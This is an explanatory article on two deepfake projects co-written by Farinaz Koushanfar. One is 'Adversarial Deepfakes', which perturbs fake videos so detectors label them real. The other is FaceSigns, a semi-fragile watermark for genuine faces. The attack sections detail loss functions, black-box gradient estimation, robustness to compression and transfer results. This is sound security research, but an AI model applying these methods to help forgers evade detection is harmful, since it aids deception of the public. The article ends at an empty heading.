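# Adversarial Deepfakes and FaceSigns: Farinaz Koushanfar's Work on Detecting Fakes and Authenticating Faces

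## Detectors, watermarks and the people behind the two projects

A deepfake is an image or video in which software, usually a neural network, has replaced, altered or animated someone's face. Farinaz Koushanfar, a professor of electrical and computer engineering at UC San Diego, has co-written two linked projects on deepfakes. "Adversarial Deepfakes" (2021) describes an attack that alters fake videos very slightly so that detection programs label them real. FaceSigns (2022), a defence, puts an invisible mark into genuine photographs. The mark should survive ordinary handling but break when somebody changes the face.

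### Face swaps and reenactment

Deng, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey of Defenses against AI-generated Visual Media*, sort face deepfakes into four types: those that invent a whole face, change an attribute such as hair colour, swap one person's identity for another's, or swap only the expression. Koushanfar's projects deal mostly with the last two types. An identity swap, or face swap, puts one person's face on footage of somebody else. An expression swap, or reenactment, keeps the person on screen but gives their face expressions taken from another person's video.

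Much of the research in this period used FaceForensics++, a public collection of videos made with four programs. *Exposing Vulnerabilities of Deepfake Detection Systems with Robust Attacks* (Hussain, Neekhara and colleagues, 2021) describes how each program works. FaceSwap, one of the four, uses classical computer graphics without machine learning. It finds landmarks on the face, fits a three-dimensional template to them, projects the result onto the target image, then blends the edges and corrects the colour.

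DeepFakes, a program that spread through online forums, uses two autoencoders. An autoencoder consists of an encoder, which compresses an image into a short code, and a decoder, which rebuilds the image from the code. The two autoencoders share an encoder but have separate decoders, one for the source person and one for the target. To make a fake, the user encodes a frame of the source and feeds the code to the target's decoder, which draws the target's face in the source's pose.

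The other two programs do reenactment. Face2Face reduces each face to a small set of numbers describing its expression and copies those numbers from the source video to the target. NeuralTextures learns one person's appearance from existing footage. It is a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which one network produces images while a second learns to tell them from real ones, and training them against each other improves both.

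Image generators now produce much more than faces. Deng and colleagues note that newer defences have to handle entire synthetic scenes, whereas the detectors in "Adversarial Deepfakes" only had to classify faces as real or fake.

### How a detector of 2020 worked

Early detectors relied on cues that researchers picked by hand. One team noticed that fake faces did not blink convincingly and built a network to spot the missing blinks. Another looked for inconsistent head poses. Hussain and colleagues point out that forgers could easily get around both by adding pictures with closed eyes and varied head positions to their training data.

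By 2020 the usual detector was a convolutional neural network (CNN), a type of network for images that learns its own cues from labelled examples. It handled a video one frame at a time. In each frame, a face tracker located the face, the software cropped and resized that region, and the CNN gave the crop a score for "real" and a score for "fake". FaceForensics++ found that classifiers did better on the cropped face than on the full picture, and its two best performers, XceptionNet and MesoNet, were both CNNs of this sort.

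Some detectors classify single frames, while others take short sequences, which might help by revealing flicker or drift that no still image can show. In the DeepFake Detection Challenge, a public competition that Facebook launched with its own large collection of fakes, the two top entries classified single frames. The third-placed team combined a frame-by-frame model with a sequence model. The winners reported that nothing they tried beyond frame-by-frame detection had improved their score on the public leaderboard.

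Hussain and colleagues also examined which parts of a face most affect a detector's verdict. They calculated how strongly each pixel influenced the output and laid the results over the frame as a heat map. The edges of the face and the eyes, lips and teeth had the most influence, and two different detectors gave similar maps. A change that misleads one detector may therefore mislead others too, so running several together may give less protection than expected.

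These systems had a known weakness even without an attacker. A CNN learns from the fakes in its training set, and Deng and colleagues report that most detectors do very well on similar material but rather poorly on material from other sources. Shehzeen Hussain, co-lead author of "Adversarial Deepfakes", told Digital Trends that forgers and detectors follow "the virus and antivirus dynamics", and that developers need to keep retraining detectors on new synthesis methods.

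A detector's alarms are also less reliable when deepfakes are rare. Suppose one video in 10,000 is a deepfake and a detector is right 95% of the time on real and fake videos alike. Out of a million videos, it would catch 95 of the 100 fakes but also flag about 50,000 genuine ones, so roughly one alarm in 527 would be correct.

For this reason, researchers often prefer a measure called AUC to plain accuracy. A detector gives each item a score, and someone must choose the threshold above which an item counts as fake. A low threshold catches more fakes but raises more false alarms. Plotting the share of fakes caught against the share of real items wrongly flagged, for every possible threshold, produces a curve, and the AUC is the area under it. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen fake scores higher than a randomly chosen real item. If three fakes score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4 and three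 real images score 0.7, 0.3 and 0.1, the fake scores higher in eight of the nine possible pairs, so the AUC is 0.89. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The AUC describes only performance on the test material, and a detector with a high AUC can still raise too many false alarms at the threshold a platform uses.

### Adversarial examples and what the attacker knows

An adversarial example is an input to which someone has made a small, deliberate change so that a model misclassifies it. To make an adversarial deepfake, a forger first produces a fake that convinces people, then adds a perturbation, a small change to the pixels meant only to fool the detector. Viewers should not notice this change.

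Let *x* be a frame of the fake video and *δ* the perturbation. The attacker looks for a *δ* that makes the detector label *x* + *δ* as real while changing no pixel value by more than a small bound *ε*. Such a *δ* is often easy to find, because anyone who has the network can calculate whether making a given pixel slightly brighter would push the score towards "real" or towards "fake". The attacker changes every pixel by a tiny step in the direction that moves the score towards "real", recalculates, and repeats. A colour crop of 256 by 256 pixels contains 196,608 separate values, so changes far too small to see can add up to a large change in the score.

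How easily this works depends on the forger's access to the detector. In a white-box attack, the forger has the detector's structure and learned parameters and can do the calculation directly. In a black-box attack, the forger can't see the internals but may still be able to submit frames and read the scores. The forger can then estimate the right direction by submitting many slightly different copies of a frame and comparing their scores, which takes hundreds of queries or more per frame.

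Hussain and colleagues acknowledge that a company can make both attacks difficult. It can keep its detector private, which rules out the white-box attack, and limit queries, which hampers the black-box one. The researchers therefore regard transfer, in which an example made to fool one model also fools another that the attacker never saw, as the practical danger. A forger could prepare a video against a freely available detector and upload it in the hope that the platform's own detector makes the same mistake. The researchers also describe universal perturbations, single patterns that work when added to every frame of any video. One skilled attacker could make such a pattern and pass it on to people with no expertise.

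### Three kinds of watermark

A digital watermark is a message hidden in the pixels of an image. In the neural-network version, an encoder embeds the message through changes too faint to see, and a decoder extracts it. Designers choose how much damage the message should withstand, which determines what the watermark is used for.

A robust watermark should survive almost any change to an image, including compression, filters and heavy editing. This suits copyright owners, who want to find their mark even after someone has altered a copy to disguise it. But such a watermark can't prove that a photograph is unaltered, because if the mark survives a face swap, the decoder will still read a valid message from the fake.

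A fragile watermark breaks at the slightest change, so it can verify files that have to stay exactly as they were, such as medical scans. It would be useless on social media, where platforms routinely resize and compress uploads, because it would flag nearly every picture.

Semi-fragile watermarks are meant to survive harmless processing but break when someone tampers with the content. The idea is older than deepfakes (Lin, Podilchuk and Delp published such a scheme in 2000), and FaceSigns applies it to faces with neural networks. Someone has to decide which processing counts as harmless. FaceSigns includes Instagram colour filters, which is sensible for holiday pictures, but a news agency's picture desk might well disagree.

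AUC can be used here too. The tester ranks images by how much of the hidden message the decoder fails to recover, rather than by a "fake" score, and AUC measures how well that ranking separates tampered images from images with only harmless changes.

### Searching for fakes or marking originals

A detector searches a suspicious file for traces of forgery. Someone must add a watermark before any forgery takes place, and a later check tests only whether the mark is intact. Deng and colleagues call detection passive and watermarking proactive. Passive detection has had far more attention, with 115 papers in their survey against 26 on watermarking. Another 23 papers deal with disruption, in which people add perturbations to their own pictures so that a generator given those pictures produces visibly spoiled output.

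The term "authentication" can mislead here. The survey uses it for watermarks placed in AI-generated media so that others can later trace or recognise the material, whereas FaceSigns marks real images. This matters in practice because labelling synthetic media requires its makers to cooperate, and a forger running private software has no reason to. Marking genuine pictures depends on photographers, camera makers and publishers, most of whom want people to believe their pictures. With this approach, defenders also don't need to learn what traces each new forgery program leaves.

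Researchers at other universities have taken the same approach. At New York University, Nasir Memon and Pawel Korus set out to build a camera system whose watermark breaks if someone alters the image, according to NYU's *Why seeing must be believing*. A group at UC Irvine built Vronicle, which produces verifiable information about a video's provenance, meaning where it came from and how it has changed since. UC Irvine's *Defeating Deepfakes at the Source* presents Vronicle as a way to prove a video's authenticity.

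The drawback of this approach is that timing becomes critical. A watermark added an hour after the photograph was taken will authenticate whatever the file contains by then, including any forgery made in the meantime. *FastStamp* (2022), a paper on running watermarking networks on reprogrammable chips, concludes that the watermark must be added at the moment of capture. A working system would then depend on camera hardware as much as on the algorithm, and according to *FastStamp*, earlier semi-fragile schemes had not been implemented in cameras or on similarly limited devices.

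### Koushanfar and her co-authors

Koushanfar made her name in hardware. Her UC San Diego profile, which links to a CV updated in March 2026, lists her field as secure and efficient computing, with an emphasis on the security of chips and AI systems. She earned her doctorate at Berkeley, spent nine years at Rice University and moved in 2016 to San Diego, where she is founding co-director of the Center of Machine-Intelligence, Computing, and Security. She has held the Siavouche Nemat-Nasser Endowed Chair since August 2024. Her patented inventions include logic locking, which protects a chip design against unauthorised copying by making the chip work properly only with a secret key. The profile also lists methods for watermarking AI models and their output and "physical proofs of provenance" among her work, but does not mention deepfakes.

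Shehzeen Hussain and Paarth Neekhara are equal first authors of both papers. Hussain earned her doctorate in computer engineering in Koushanfar's ACES Lab at UC San Diego and, according to the lab's news page, won the department's 2024 prize for best dissertation. Neekhara was a doctoral student in computer science and worked with Julian McAuley, a computer science professor who co-authored both papers. Malhar Jere, from Koushanfar's department, also co-authored "Adversarial Deepfakes", and Xinqiao Zhang and Ke Huang also co-authored the FaceSigns paper. The work belongs to both laboratories, and Patringenaru (2021), in *Deepfake detectors can be defeated, computer scientists show for the first time*, a story for the computer science department, credits the attack to McAuley's lab.

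Koushanfar appears to have made no public statement about deepfakes. UC San Diego's press release, *Deepfake Detectors can be Defeated, Computer Scientists Show for the First Time*, quotes only Hussain and Neekhara. Her position has to be inferred from jointly written papers, whose claims belong to all their authors.

The authors posted "Adversarial Deepfakes" as a preprint in February 2020 and presented it in January 2021 at WACV, a conference on applications of computer vision. The "first time" in the university's headline makes sense only if one counts from the preprint, because Gandhi and Jain published a conference paper called *Adversarial Perturbations Fool Deepfake Detectors* during 2020. A longer journal version of "Adversarial Deepfakes" followed in 2021, with Brian Dolhansky, Joanna Bitton and Cristian Canton Ferrer of Facebook AI joining as authors. It added the work on transfer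 and universal perturbations and tested the attacks on the three winning detectors from Facebook's challenge. The FaceSigns preprint came out in April 2022 and its journal version in 2024.

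## How fake videos were made to pass as real

In *Adversarial Deepfakes*, Hussain, Neekhara and colleagues (2020) altered finished fake videos frame by frame. They changed only the cropped face, then put it back into the frame. They kept every pixel change within the bound *ε*. They chose this kind of limit because it lets the changes be calculated quickly, and a video can have thousands of frames.

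### Lowering the score gap

The forger needs a number that measures how far a frame still is from passing. A detector's network calculates a raw score for each label, Z_fake and Z_real, and a last step converts the two scores into probabilities. The researchers used the gap between the raw scores as their measure, or "loss":

max(Z_fake − Z_real, 0)

Suppose a frame scores 4 for "fake" and 1 for "real". The loss is then 3, and the detector gives a probability of about 95% that the frame is fake. Each small pixel change that lowers the loss brings the scores closer together. When the loss reaches 0, the score for "real" is at least as high as the score for "fake". The loss can't go below 0, so the calculation doesn't keep altering a frame that already passes, which helps keep the changes invisible.

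Raw scores are also more useful than probabilities when a detector is almost certain. If the gap shrinks from 10 to 9, the probability of "fake" barely moves, from 99.995% to 99.988%, but the loss falls by a full point, so the forger can tell that the change helped.

### Surviving compression

When a platform compresses an upload, it throws away fine detail, and a faint perturbation consists largely of fine detail. The researchers therefore made a robust version of the attack. Instead of lowering the loss for one exact frame, it lowers the average loss over many randomly altered copies: some blurred, some with added noise, some shifted sideways or up and down, some shrunk and enlarged again. If *t* stands for one such random alteration, the forger minimises the average of

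max(Z_fake(*t*(*x*)) − Z_real(*t*(*x*)), 0)

A perturbation does well on this average only if it still works after blurring and shifting, and such a perturbation has a better chance of surviving other kinds of damage too. None of the four alterations was compression, so the compression tests were a fair check of whether the method generalises.

### Working without the detector's internals

In a black-box attack, the forger has to estimate which pixel changes make the detector more likely to classify a frame as real. The forger adds a pattern of random noise to the frame, submits it to the detector and reads the probability of "real", then repeats the test with the same pattern subtracted from the original frame. If adding the pattern gives 12% and subtracting it gives 8%, the pattern points in a useful direction and gets a positive weight; if the results are reversed, the weight is negative.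 Averaging many weighted patterns gives an estimate of the direction that a white-box attacker would calculate. The robust version also applies the random blurs, shifts and other transformations to the submitted copies.

This black-box setting is rather favorable to the forger. Hussain and colleagues assume that the forger knows how the detection system is arranged and which face tracker it uses, and that the detector returns exact probabilities. A platform that answered only "real" or "fake" would not reveal the probabilities the estimate depends on.

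The team did not release its code. According to UC San Diego's press release, it wanted to keep the code away from hostile parties.

### What the experiments measured

In their main tests, Hussain and colleagues attacked XceptionNet and MesoNet separately, using 70 fake videos from each of the four programs in FaceForensics++. Before any attack, XceptionNet's accuracy was between 92% and 98%, depending on the program, and MesoNet's was between 77% and 90%. The table shows the average attack success rates. "Compressed" means that they saved each frame as a JPEG.

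| Attack | XceptionNet, uncompressed | XceptionNet, compressed | MesoNet, uncompressed | MesoNet, compressed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White-box | 99.85% | 58.46% | 98.15% | 92.72% |
| Robust white-box | 99.91% | 98.23% | 99.67% | 99.50% |
| Black-box | 94.73% | 63.69% | 85.92% | 78.18% |
| Robust black-box | 96.19% | 83.94% | 86.43% | 78.33% |

With full access to the detector and no compression, the attack almost never failed. Compression lowered its average success rate against XceptionNet to 58.46%, but the rate varied widely, from about 43% for DeepFakes and FaceSwap videos to 95% for NeuralTextures. These figures count frames, and a platform has to combine the verdicts on many frames into one verdict on the video. At 58%, the result depends on how the platform combines them, whereas at 98% most rules would let the video through. Some of MesoNet's frames may count as successes only because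 the detector would have misclassified them even without the attack.

The averaging explains only part of the rise from 58.46% to 98.23%, because the robust attack also made larger changes. Its biggest pixel change in a frame averaged 1.3% of the full brightness range, compared with 0.4% for the plain attack. When the researchers compared the two at the same size of change, 0.8%, success on compressed video was 84.96% for the robust attack and 74.69% for the plain one. So the averaging added about ten percentage points at that size, and the rest of the gain came from the larger changes.

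"Adversarial Deepfakes" also tested H.264, the format most people use to share video. At a high compression level, the robust white-box attack still succeeded on 80.39% of frames against XceptionNet and 90.50% against MesoNet.

A detector that examines several frames together was also vulnerable. The team used 200 fake videos from Facebook's DeepFake Detection Challenge to attack a sequence model from the third-placed entry, which classifies seven frames at a time. Its accuracy fell from 91.74% to 0% under the robust white-box attack, even with compression, though the forger had to make larger changes than against the single-frame detectors. Without access to the model's internals, the robust attack succeeded on only 51.02% of compressed sequences.

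Some averages in the paper's text don't match its tables. For the robust white-box attack on XceptionNet with compression, the text has 98.07% and the table 98.23%. For the plain black-box attack without compression, the text has 97.04% and the table 94.73%. The table values are safer to quote because they are the correct means of the four programs' results.

UC San Diego's press release adds to the confusion by mixing detectors and settings, so anyone reading it alone would take its figures for results on a single system. Its figure for compressed video when the forger has full access, 84.96%, comes from a comparison on XceptionNet that limited the size of the changes. Its figures for a forger who can only submit queries, 86.43% and 78.33%, are for MesoNet.

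### From queries to transfer

The black-box attack needed an average of 985 queries per frame, and the robust version needed 2,153. A 300-frame clip, about ten seconds long, would take roughly 296,000 queries, or 646,000 for the robust version. A platform could easily notice someone submitting hundreds of thousands of near-identical faces.

The researchers therefore conceded that query limits would stop the attack. Neekhara, Dolhansky and colleagues (2020) added that a service could also hide the raw scores, and turned to transfer attacks instead. One of the two lead authors wrote that paper, *Adversarial Threats to DeepFake Detection*, with Facebook AI and without Koushanfar.

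Attacks transfer less easily between deepfake detectors than between ordinary image classifiers, because each detector may use a different face tracker and crop and resize the face differently. Any of these steps can spoil a delicate perturbation. Averaging over shifts and resizing helps for the same reason as with compression. In the 2021 journal version, Hussain and colleagues tested this on four detectors by the challenge's three winning teams, using 100 fake and 100 real videos. They altered the real videos to make the detectors label them fake, which could help someone dismiss genuine footage.

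The results depended heavily on which detector the forger used to prepare the videos. Videos prepared against the detector from NTech Lab, the third-placed team, fooled the other three at rates of 99%, 76.5% and 72%, with the highest rate against a detector with the same network design. Videos prepared against another team's XceptionNet succeeded only 33.5% to 49% of the time. A forger wouldn't know in advance which public detector would work best, but trying several would take little effort.

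The team also tested universal perturbations, which are single patterns that can be added to any video. A pattern made using only NTech Lab's detector fooled each of the three other detectors at least 75% of the time. But it changed pixels by up to 16% of the brightness range and was easier to see than perturbations made for individual frames. Weaker patterns, below about 10%, were fairly hard to notice and could still often fool the detectors.

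The published success rates for transfer and shared patterns are for uncompressed video, but a forger who uploads to a platform would also need the video to fool the detector after the platform compresses it.

### Three teams, one idea

If we go by the preprint's date, UC San Diego's "first time" claim holds for video but is less clear-cut for still images. In March 2020, a month after the preprint, Gandhi and Jain at the University of Southern California released *Adversarial Perturbations Fool Deepfake Detectors*, which used pictures of celebrities. They described the San Diego paper as concurrent work that had extended the idea to videos.

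In their own transfer experiments, fakes prepared against one detector cut another's accuracy on fake images from 99.7% to 8.9%. Neekhara and colleagues published their transfer results eight months later, in November.

Carlini and Farid followed in April 2020 with *Evading Deepfake-Image Detectors with White- and Black-Box Attacks*. They reduced one detector's AUC from 0.95 to 0.0005 with full access to the detector, and to 0.22 without it. At 0.0005, the detector nearly always ranked fakes as more genuine than real images. Some later researchers credit Carlini and Farid with first exploring this weakness in detectors of AI-generated images. The San Diego paper has the earliest date of the three, but the teams worked in parallel and developed the basic idea independently.

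### Training detectors on attacks

Hussain and colleagues recommended that developers test a detector against an adversary who knows about it and adapts, since the usual tests assume a forger who only wants to fool people. They also recommended adversarial training, in which an attacker keeps producing fakes that beat the current detector and the detector keeps learning from them. They called robustness to adversarial examples "necessary but not sufficient". A forger could train the deepfake generator itself to beat the detector, and a new generation method might defeat a detector without any perturbation.

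The paper did not test adversarial training, but Gandhi and Jain tried two other defences. One made the detector less sensitive to small pixel changes, which helped only a little. The other rebuilt each image with a separate network and stopped before the perturbation reappeared. In a sample of 100 images, this let the detector catch 95% of the fakes that had fooled it, but it took almost 30 minutes per image. At that rate, a 300-frame clip would take about 150 hours.

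A much fuller test of adversarial training came in January 2026 with *Deepfake detectors are DUMB*, a study from the defence and technology company Thales. Serrano, Umlil and Thomas (2026) trained five detectors on FaceForensics++ and tried three attacks on them: a quick one-step attack, a stronger one that repeats the step, and one designed for deepfake detectors. In the easiest case for the defender, the attacker used the same type of model as the defender, and the attacked images came from the same collection as the training data. In the hardest, the attacker used a different model, and the images came from Celeb-DF, a collection the detectors had never trained on. The table shows some of the average attack success rates.

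| Adversarial training used | Same model and data | Different model and data |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.7% | 55.8% |
| Repeated attack, examples made with several models | 16.1% | 54.1% |
| All three attacks, examples made with the detector's own model type | 1.1% | 60.8% |
| Deepfake-specific attack, examples made with several models | 32.2% | 48.9% |
| One-step attack, examples made with the detector's own model type | 31.5% | 66.0% |

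Adversarial training works very well against attacks like those in the training set. One strategy cut the success rate of such attacks to 1.1%, but it made the detectors slightly worse when both the model and the data changed. In that harder case, the best strategy lowered the success rate by only about seven percentage points, and several strategies raised it. Serrano and colleagues suspect that detectors learn the peculiarities of the attacks they have seen and become less accurate on others.

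The attacks did not cause all of the failures in the right-hand column. The success rate counts every attacked image that a detector gets wrong, and these detectors were already weaker on Celeb-DF, with an AUC of 0.80 against 0.95 on FaceForensics++. Adversarial training slightly raised the AUC on unattacked Celeb-DF images, to about 0.82 or 0.83, and hardly affected results on FaceForensics++. There seems little reason not to use it, as long as nobody treats a good result on familiar attacks as proof of security.

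Newer detectors are also vulnerable. In *RAID*, Eddoubi, Ricker and colleagues (2025) built a public test set of 216,000 adversarial images, made by attacking seven detectors at once. The set covers AI-generated pictures of all kinds rather than face videos. At the middle attack strength, five independently trained detectors that were not used to make the images lost between 20% and 81% of their AUC. One fell from 0.93 to 0.34. Random noise of similar size did much less damage, so the cause was the design of the perturbation and not simply poorer image quality.

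RAID also helps explain the uneven transfer results of 2021. Perturbations made against a single detector worked mainly on detectors with a related design, and each left at least one of the others almost unaffected. Attacking several designs together removed most of this protection, so the forger no longer had to guess the target's design. In a small trial on 50 generated images, Sightengine's commercial detector recognised 66% before the attack and none afterwards, while Hive's fell from 60% to 44%. The middle-strength perturbations measurably distort the images, though, and Eddoubi and colleagues do not call them imperceptible.

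### New fakes without any attack

The San Diego authors also warned about generation methods missing from the training data, and this warning may matter more in practice. In *Towards Real-World Deepfake Detection*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2025) made over 60,000 fake face images and 1,000 videos with nine commercial online services, without adding adversarial perturbations. They reasoned that most people who make deepfakes use a convenient website rather than run research code.

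XceptionNet, trained on FaceForensics++, had an AUC of 0.999 on that collection. On the new fakes it scored 0.71 for reenactment, 0.59 for altered attributes, 0.50 for entirely synthetic faces and 0.36 for face swaps. DIRE, a newer detector designed for images from diffusion models (the technique behind many current image generators), did better, scoring 0.93 on reenactment and 0.83 on synthetic faces, but only 0.57 on face swaps.

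Training on the new fakes helped DIRE considerably, but not under all conditions. On reenactment, its AUC was 0.998 after mild JPEG compression and 0.36 after heavy compression. Ordinary handling of a file can destroy both the traces a detector needs and a forger's perturbation.

Shi and colleagues made these fakes for the test and picked convincing ones by hand, so the detectors' scores may differ from what a platform would see. Deepfake-Eval-2024 is closer to real conditions because it collects video, audio and images that circulated on social media and detection platforms. Still, the drop in scores on fakes from commercial tools suggests that many forgers don't need the attack in "Adversarial Deepfakes". Switching to a service that the detector's developers haven't covered may be enough, and it requires no knowledge of machine learning. Developers can retrain the detector for each new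 service, but only after its fakes exist. FaceSigns was meant to avoid this disadvantage.

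## How FaceSigns marks a genuine face

In *FaceSigns*, Neekhara, Hussain and colleagues (2022) turned from detectors to watermarks because new forgery programs get past detectors and small perturbations fool them. They proposed marking real images with a hidden message, ideally inside the camera, and checking later whether the message is still readable.

### From photograph to verdict

The encoder takes a 256-by-256-pixel colour picture of a face and a 128-bit message. The message might identify the camera or contain a secret known only to the people who check images. The owner encrypts the message first, so that someone who gets hold of the encoder still can't write a valid message into a forgery.

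A learned layer turns the 128-bit message into a 96 by 96 grid of numbers, which the software enlarges to the size of the photograph. The encoder then treats the grid as a fourth colour channel beside red, green and blue. The encoder is a U-Net, a network that shrinks an image step by step and then enlarges it, with shortcuts that carry fine detail from the first half to the second. Its output looks almost the same as the original photograph. The photograph has 1,536 colour values for each bit of the message.

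People then share the photograph through apps that compress it or change its colours. To check a copy, the decoder, also a U-Net, produces a number between 0 and 1 for each of the 128 bits. The software compares the resulting bits with the original message, which the checker must already know. The percentage of bits that match is the bit recovery accuracy. If it is below a chosen threshold, the system labels the image as manipulated.

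An image with no watermark would match about 64 of the 128 bits by luck. Encryption makes the message look random, so the matches behave like coin tosses, and the chance of 110 or more matches is below one in a million billion. An unmarked image is therefore very unlikely to pass by accident.

In a group photograph, a face detector finds each face, and the software crops, resizes and marks it, then puts it back. Neekhara and colleagues tested this without any tampering on 400 pictures with two to six faces each, and the decoder read 99.50% of the bits.

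### Training for two opposite results

The encoder and decoder train together. Each time the encoder marks an image, the training program makes two altered copies, one with harmless processing and one with simulated tampering, and the decoder reads both. Let *s* be the true message, s_b the reading from the harmless ("benign") copy and s_m the reading from the tampered ("malicious") copy. The message loss is

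L1(s, s_b) − L1(s, s_m)

L1 measures the average difference between the true bits and the decoder's readings, from 0 when every bit is right to 1 when every bit is completely wrong. If the error is 0.02 on the harmless copy and 0.50 on the tampered one, the loss is −0.48. Training lowers the loss by making the first error smaller and the second larger.

With only this loss, the encoder could succeed by drawing an obvious pattern across the face. Neekhara and colleagues therefore added three measures of how much the marked image differs from the original. The first is the average difference between pixels, and the second is the average squared difference, which penalises large changes more heavily. The third, LPIPS, compares a neural network's responses to the two images and is closer to how people judge similarity.

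They also trained a third network, a discriminator, to distinguish marked photographs from originals, while training the encoder to make that distinction harder, much as in a GAN. The discriminator scores patches of 32 by 32 pixels and averages the results. Neekhara's 2023 doctoral dissertation, *Synthesis and Robust Detection of AI-generated Media*, lists weights of 1 for both the message loss and LPIPS, and 0.1 for the discriminator.

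The harmless processing includes blurring, JPEG compression, colour and contrast changes, shrinking and re-enlarging the image, shifts of up to ten pixels, and rotations of up to ten degrees. The training program picks one of these at a time, or none, and then has to work backwards through the alteration to calculate which changes to the encoder would lower the loss. JPEG's rounding blocks that calculation, so the researchers used a smooth approximation of JPEG.

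### Simulating a forgery

Neekhara and colleagues chose not to make the tampered copies the obvious way, by running a deepfake program on marked images, because a watermark trained that way might break only under the programs in its training set. Like the detectors, FaceSigns would then be weak against unfamiliar forgeries.

They removed most of the watermark from the eyes, nose and lips instead. Software outlines these features and builds a mask *M*, which has the value 1 everywhere else and a small fraction inside the outlines. If *x* is the original image and x_w the marked one, the tampered copy is

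g_m(x_w) = M · x_w + (1 − M) · x

Suppose a pixel has a value of 100 in the original image and the watermark raises it to 103. On the cheek, where *M* is 1, it stays at 103. On the lips, if *M* is 0.1, it becomes 0.1 × 103 + 0.9 × 100, or 100.3, so only a tenth of the watermark's change is left.

The tampered copy shows the same person with the same expression, and only the hidden mark has changed. The decoder has to learn to misread the whole message when the mark is missing from a few small areas, because it can't learn what a fake looks like from such examples.

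The method assumes that every deepfake program alters the eyes, nose or lips and so damages the watermark there. This assumption is reasonable for face swaps and reenactment, but it doesn't cover edits that replace the background and leave the face alone.

### What the 2022 tests measured

The team trained FaceSigns on CelebA, a collection of more than 200,000 celebrity photographs, and held back 1,000 images for testing. They compared it with StegaStamp and HiDDeN, two neural watermarks designed to be robust, and with a semi-fragile scheme that Ho and Li published in 2004, before neural networks became dominant in the field.

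To measure how visible the marks were, they used the peak signal-to-noise ratio, or PSNR. It compares the average squared change to a pixel value, the MSE, with the largest possible value:

PSNR = 10 · log10(255² / MSE)

The result is in decibels, with a higher figure meaning a fainter mark. FaceSigns scored 36.08, which corresponds to a typical change of about 4 brightness levels out of 255, or 1.6%. That is more than the robust attack in "Adversarial Deepfakes" needed to fool XceptionNet, since even the largest change in a frame averaged 1.3% in that attack. StegaStamp scored 29.39 and HiDDeN 27.57, or typical changes of about 9 and 11 levels. StegaStamp's task was also easier, because it hid only 100 bits in a larger picture.

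The researchers then altered the marked images in ways not used in training. They compressed the images with JPEG at a quality setting of 50 and applied three imitation Instagram filters from an open-source library. For the forgeries, they used the FaceSwap program and two neural face swappers, SimSwap and Few-Shot Face Translation (FSFT). The table shows the average bit recovery accuracy.

| Watermark | JPEG-50 | Instagram filters | SimSwap | FSFT | FaceSwap |
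|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FaceSigns | 98.38% | 97.40–99.32% | 64.93% | 52.21% | 31.77% |
| FaceSigns, harmless processing only | 97.26% | 99.19–99.53% | 97.29% | 89.76% | 68.99% |
| FaceSigns, no alterations in training | 50.07% | 98.39–99.67% | 51.04% | 52.00% | 51.36% |
| StegaStamp | 99.87% | 99.39–99.84% | 98.34% | 97.42% | 97.43% |
| HiDDeN | 68.48% | 94.52% | 85.48% | 72.33% | 74.23% |
| Ho and Li's scheme | 55.04% | 94.98–96.41% | 57.62% | 57.61% | 88.59% |

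In the finished FaceSigns system, the decoder read about 126 of the 128 bits correctly after compression and between 125 and 127 after the filters. After the three face swaps, it read about 83, 67 and 41 correctly. A threshold of 110 bits would separate the averages for compression and filters from those for face swaps, with a wide margin on either side.

Individual images vary more than the averages do. Across all the harmless and malicious alterations together, FaceSigns had an AUC of 0.996, close to a perfect ranking. Neekhara and colleagues did not recommend a threshold, so users would have to choose one.

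SimSwap left the most of the watermark intact, with 83 bits correct. That is 19 more than expected by chance, so part of the message survived the swap. The count is still well below a threshold of 110, but a program that disturbed the watermark less could narrow the gap.

### What the tampering term adds

The team trained the versions in the second and third rows of the table to find out what each part of the method contributed. Under compression, the version with no alterations in training behaved like a fragile watermark, and its accuracy fell to 50.07%, no better than guessing.

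Training on harmless processing alone solved the compression problem, but the decoder still read 97.29% of the bits, or about 125 of 128, after a SimSwap face swap. It would have certified the forgery as genuine. So would StegaStamp, whose decoder read 98.34% of the bits. A face swap replaces only part of a picture, and StegaStamp's message can survive even when something covers a large part of the image.

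Adding the simulated tampering cut accuracy after SimSwap from 97.29% to 64.93%. Accuracy after the filters fell by only about two percentage points at most, while PSNR and accuracy after JPEG-50 both rose slightly.

StegaStamp has an AUC of 0.894 despite these figures because AUC depends only on the order of the scores, and StegaStamp loses slightly more bits after a face swap than after harmless processing. A threshold would have to separate images that differ by perhaps two bits in a hundred, so a little extra compression could easily change the result. With FaceSigns, the averages for harmless and malicious changes are more than 40 bits apart.

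The 31.77% of bits recovered after FaceSwap is well below the 50% that guessing would give, because the message loss rewards wrong bits over random ones. Random output on a tampered copy gives an error of 0.5, while getting nine bits in ten confidently wrong raises the error to 0.9 and lowers the loss. Training therefore encourages the decoder to reverse bits when it finds damage it has learned to recognise. This doesn't affect the verdict, which depends only on whether enough bits match. A score below 50% doesn't mean the forgery destroyed more of the message, since flipping every decoded bit after FaceSwap would recover about 68% of it.

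### Video and changes outside the face

The 2024 journal version extended FaceSigns to video and to tampering anywhere in the picture. Neekhara's dissertation reprints the 2023 manuscript, which was then under review, and describes both additions.

Training on still-image alterations had not made the watermark survive video compression. Formats such as H.264 compress each frame and save more space by storing what changes from one frame to the next. No smooth approximation of this was readily available, so the team trained with actual H.264 compression. The program marks consecutive frames, saves them as an H.264 file, reads the compressed frames back and passes them to the decoder. When it works backwards to improve the encoder, it treats the compression step as if it had changed nothing. This shortcut, called a straight-through estimator, gives only a rough direction for each improvement,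 but Neekhara reports that it significantly improved recovery from highly compressed videos. Training used compression settings from 5 to 25, where higher numbers mean heavier compression, while the harshest H.264 test in "Adversarial Deepfakes" used 40.

To detect tampering outside the face, the program removes most of the watermark from randomly placed rectangles as well as from facial features. The team also trained on MIRFLICKR, a varied collection of a million photographs, so that the system did not depend on celebrity portraits. In the test, they replaced patches covering 10% to 50% of each image with pieces of another picture. The decoder read 51.61% of the bits correctly, compared with 98.21% for StegaStamp and 97.26% for the version of FaceSigns trained only on harmless processing.

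The wider training made the mark slightly stronger, with a PSNR of 35.43 instead of 36.08. The dissertation's figures for compression, filters and face swaps match the 2022 figures to two decimal places. A retrained network would be very unlikely to reproduce them all exactly, so the table may combine results from two versions of the system. If so, it doesn't show that a single network achieved both the face-swap results and the result for replaced patches.

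Neekhara also presents the list of harmless changes as adjustable, though each new list would require training the networks again.

### A smaller encoder and the claim to be first

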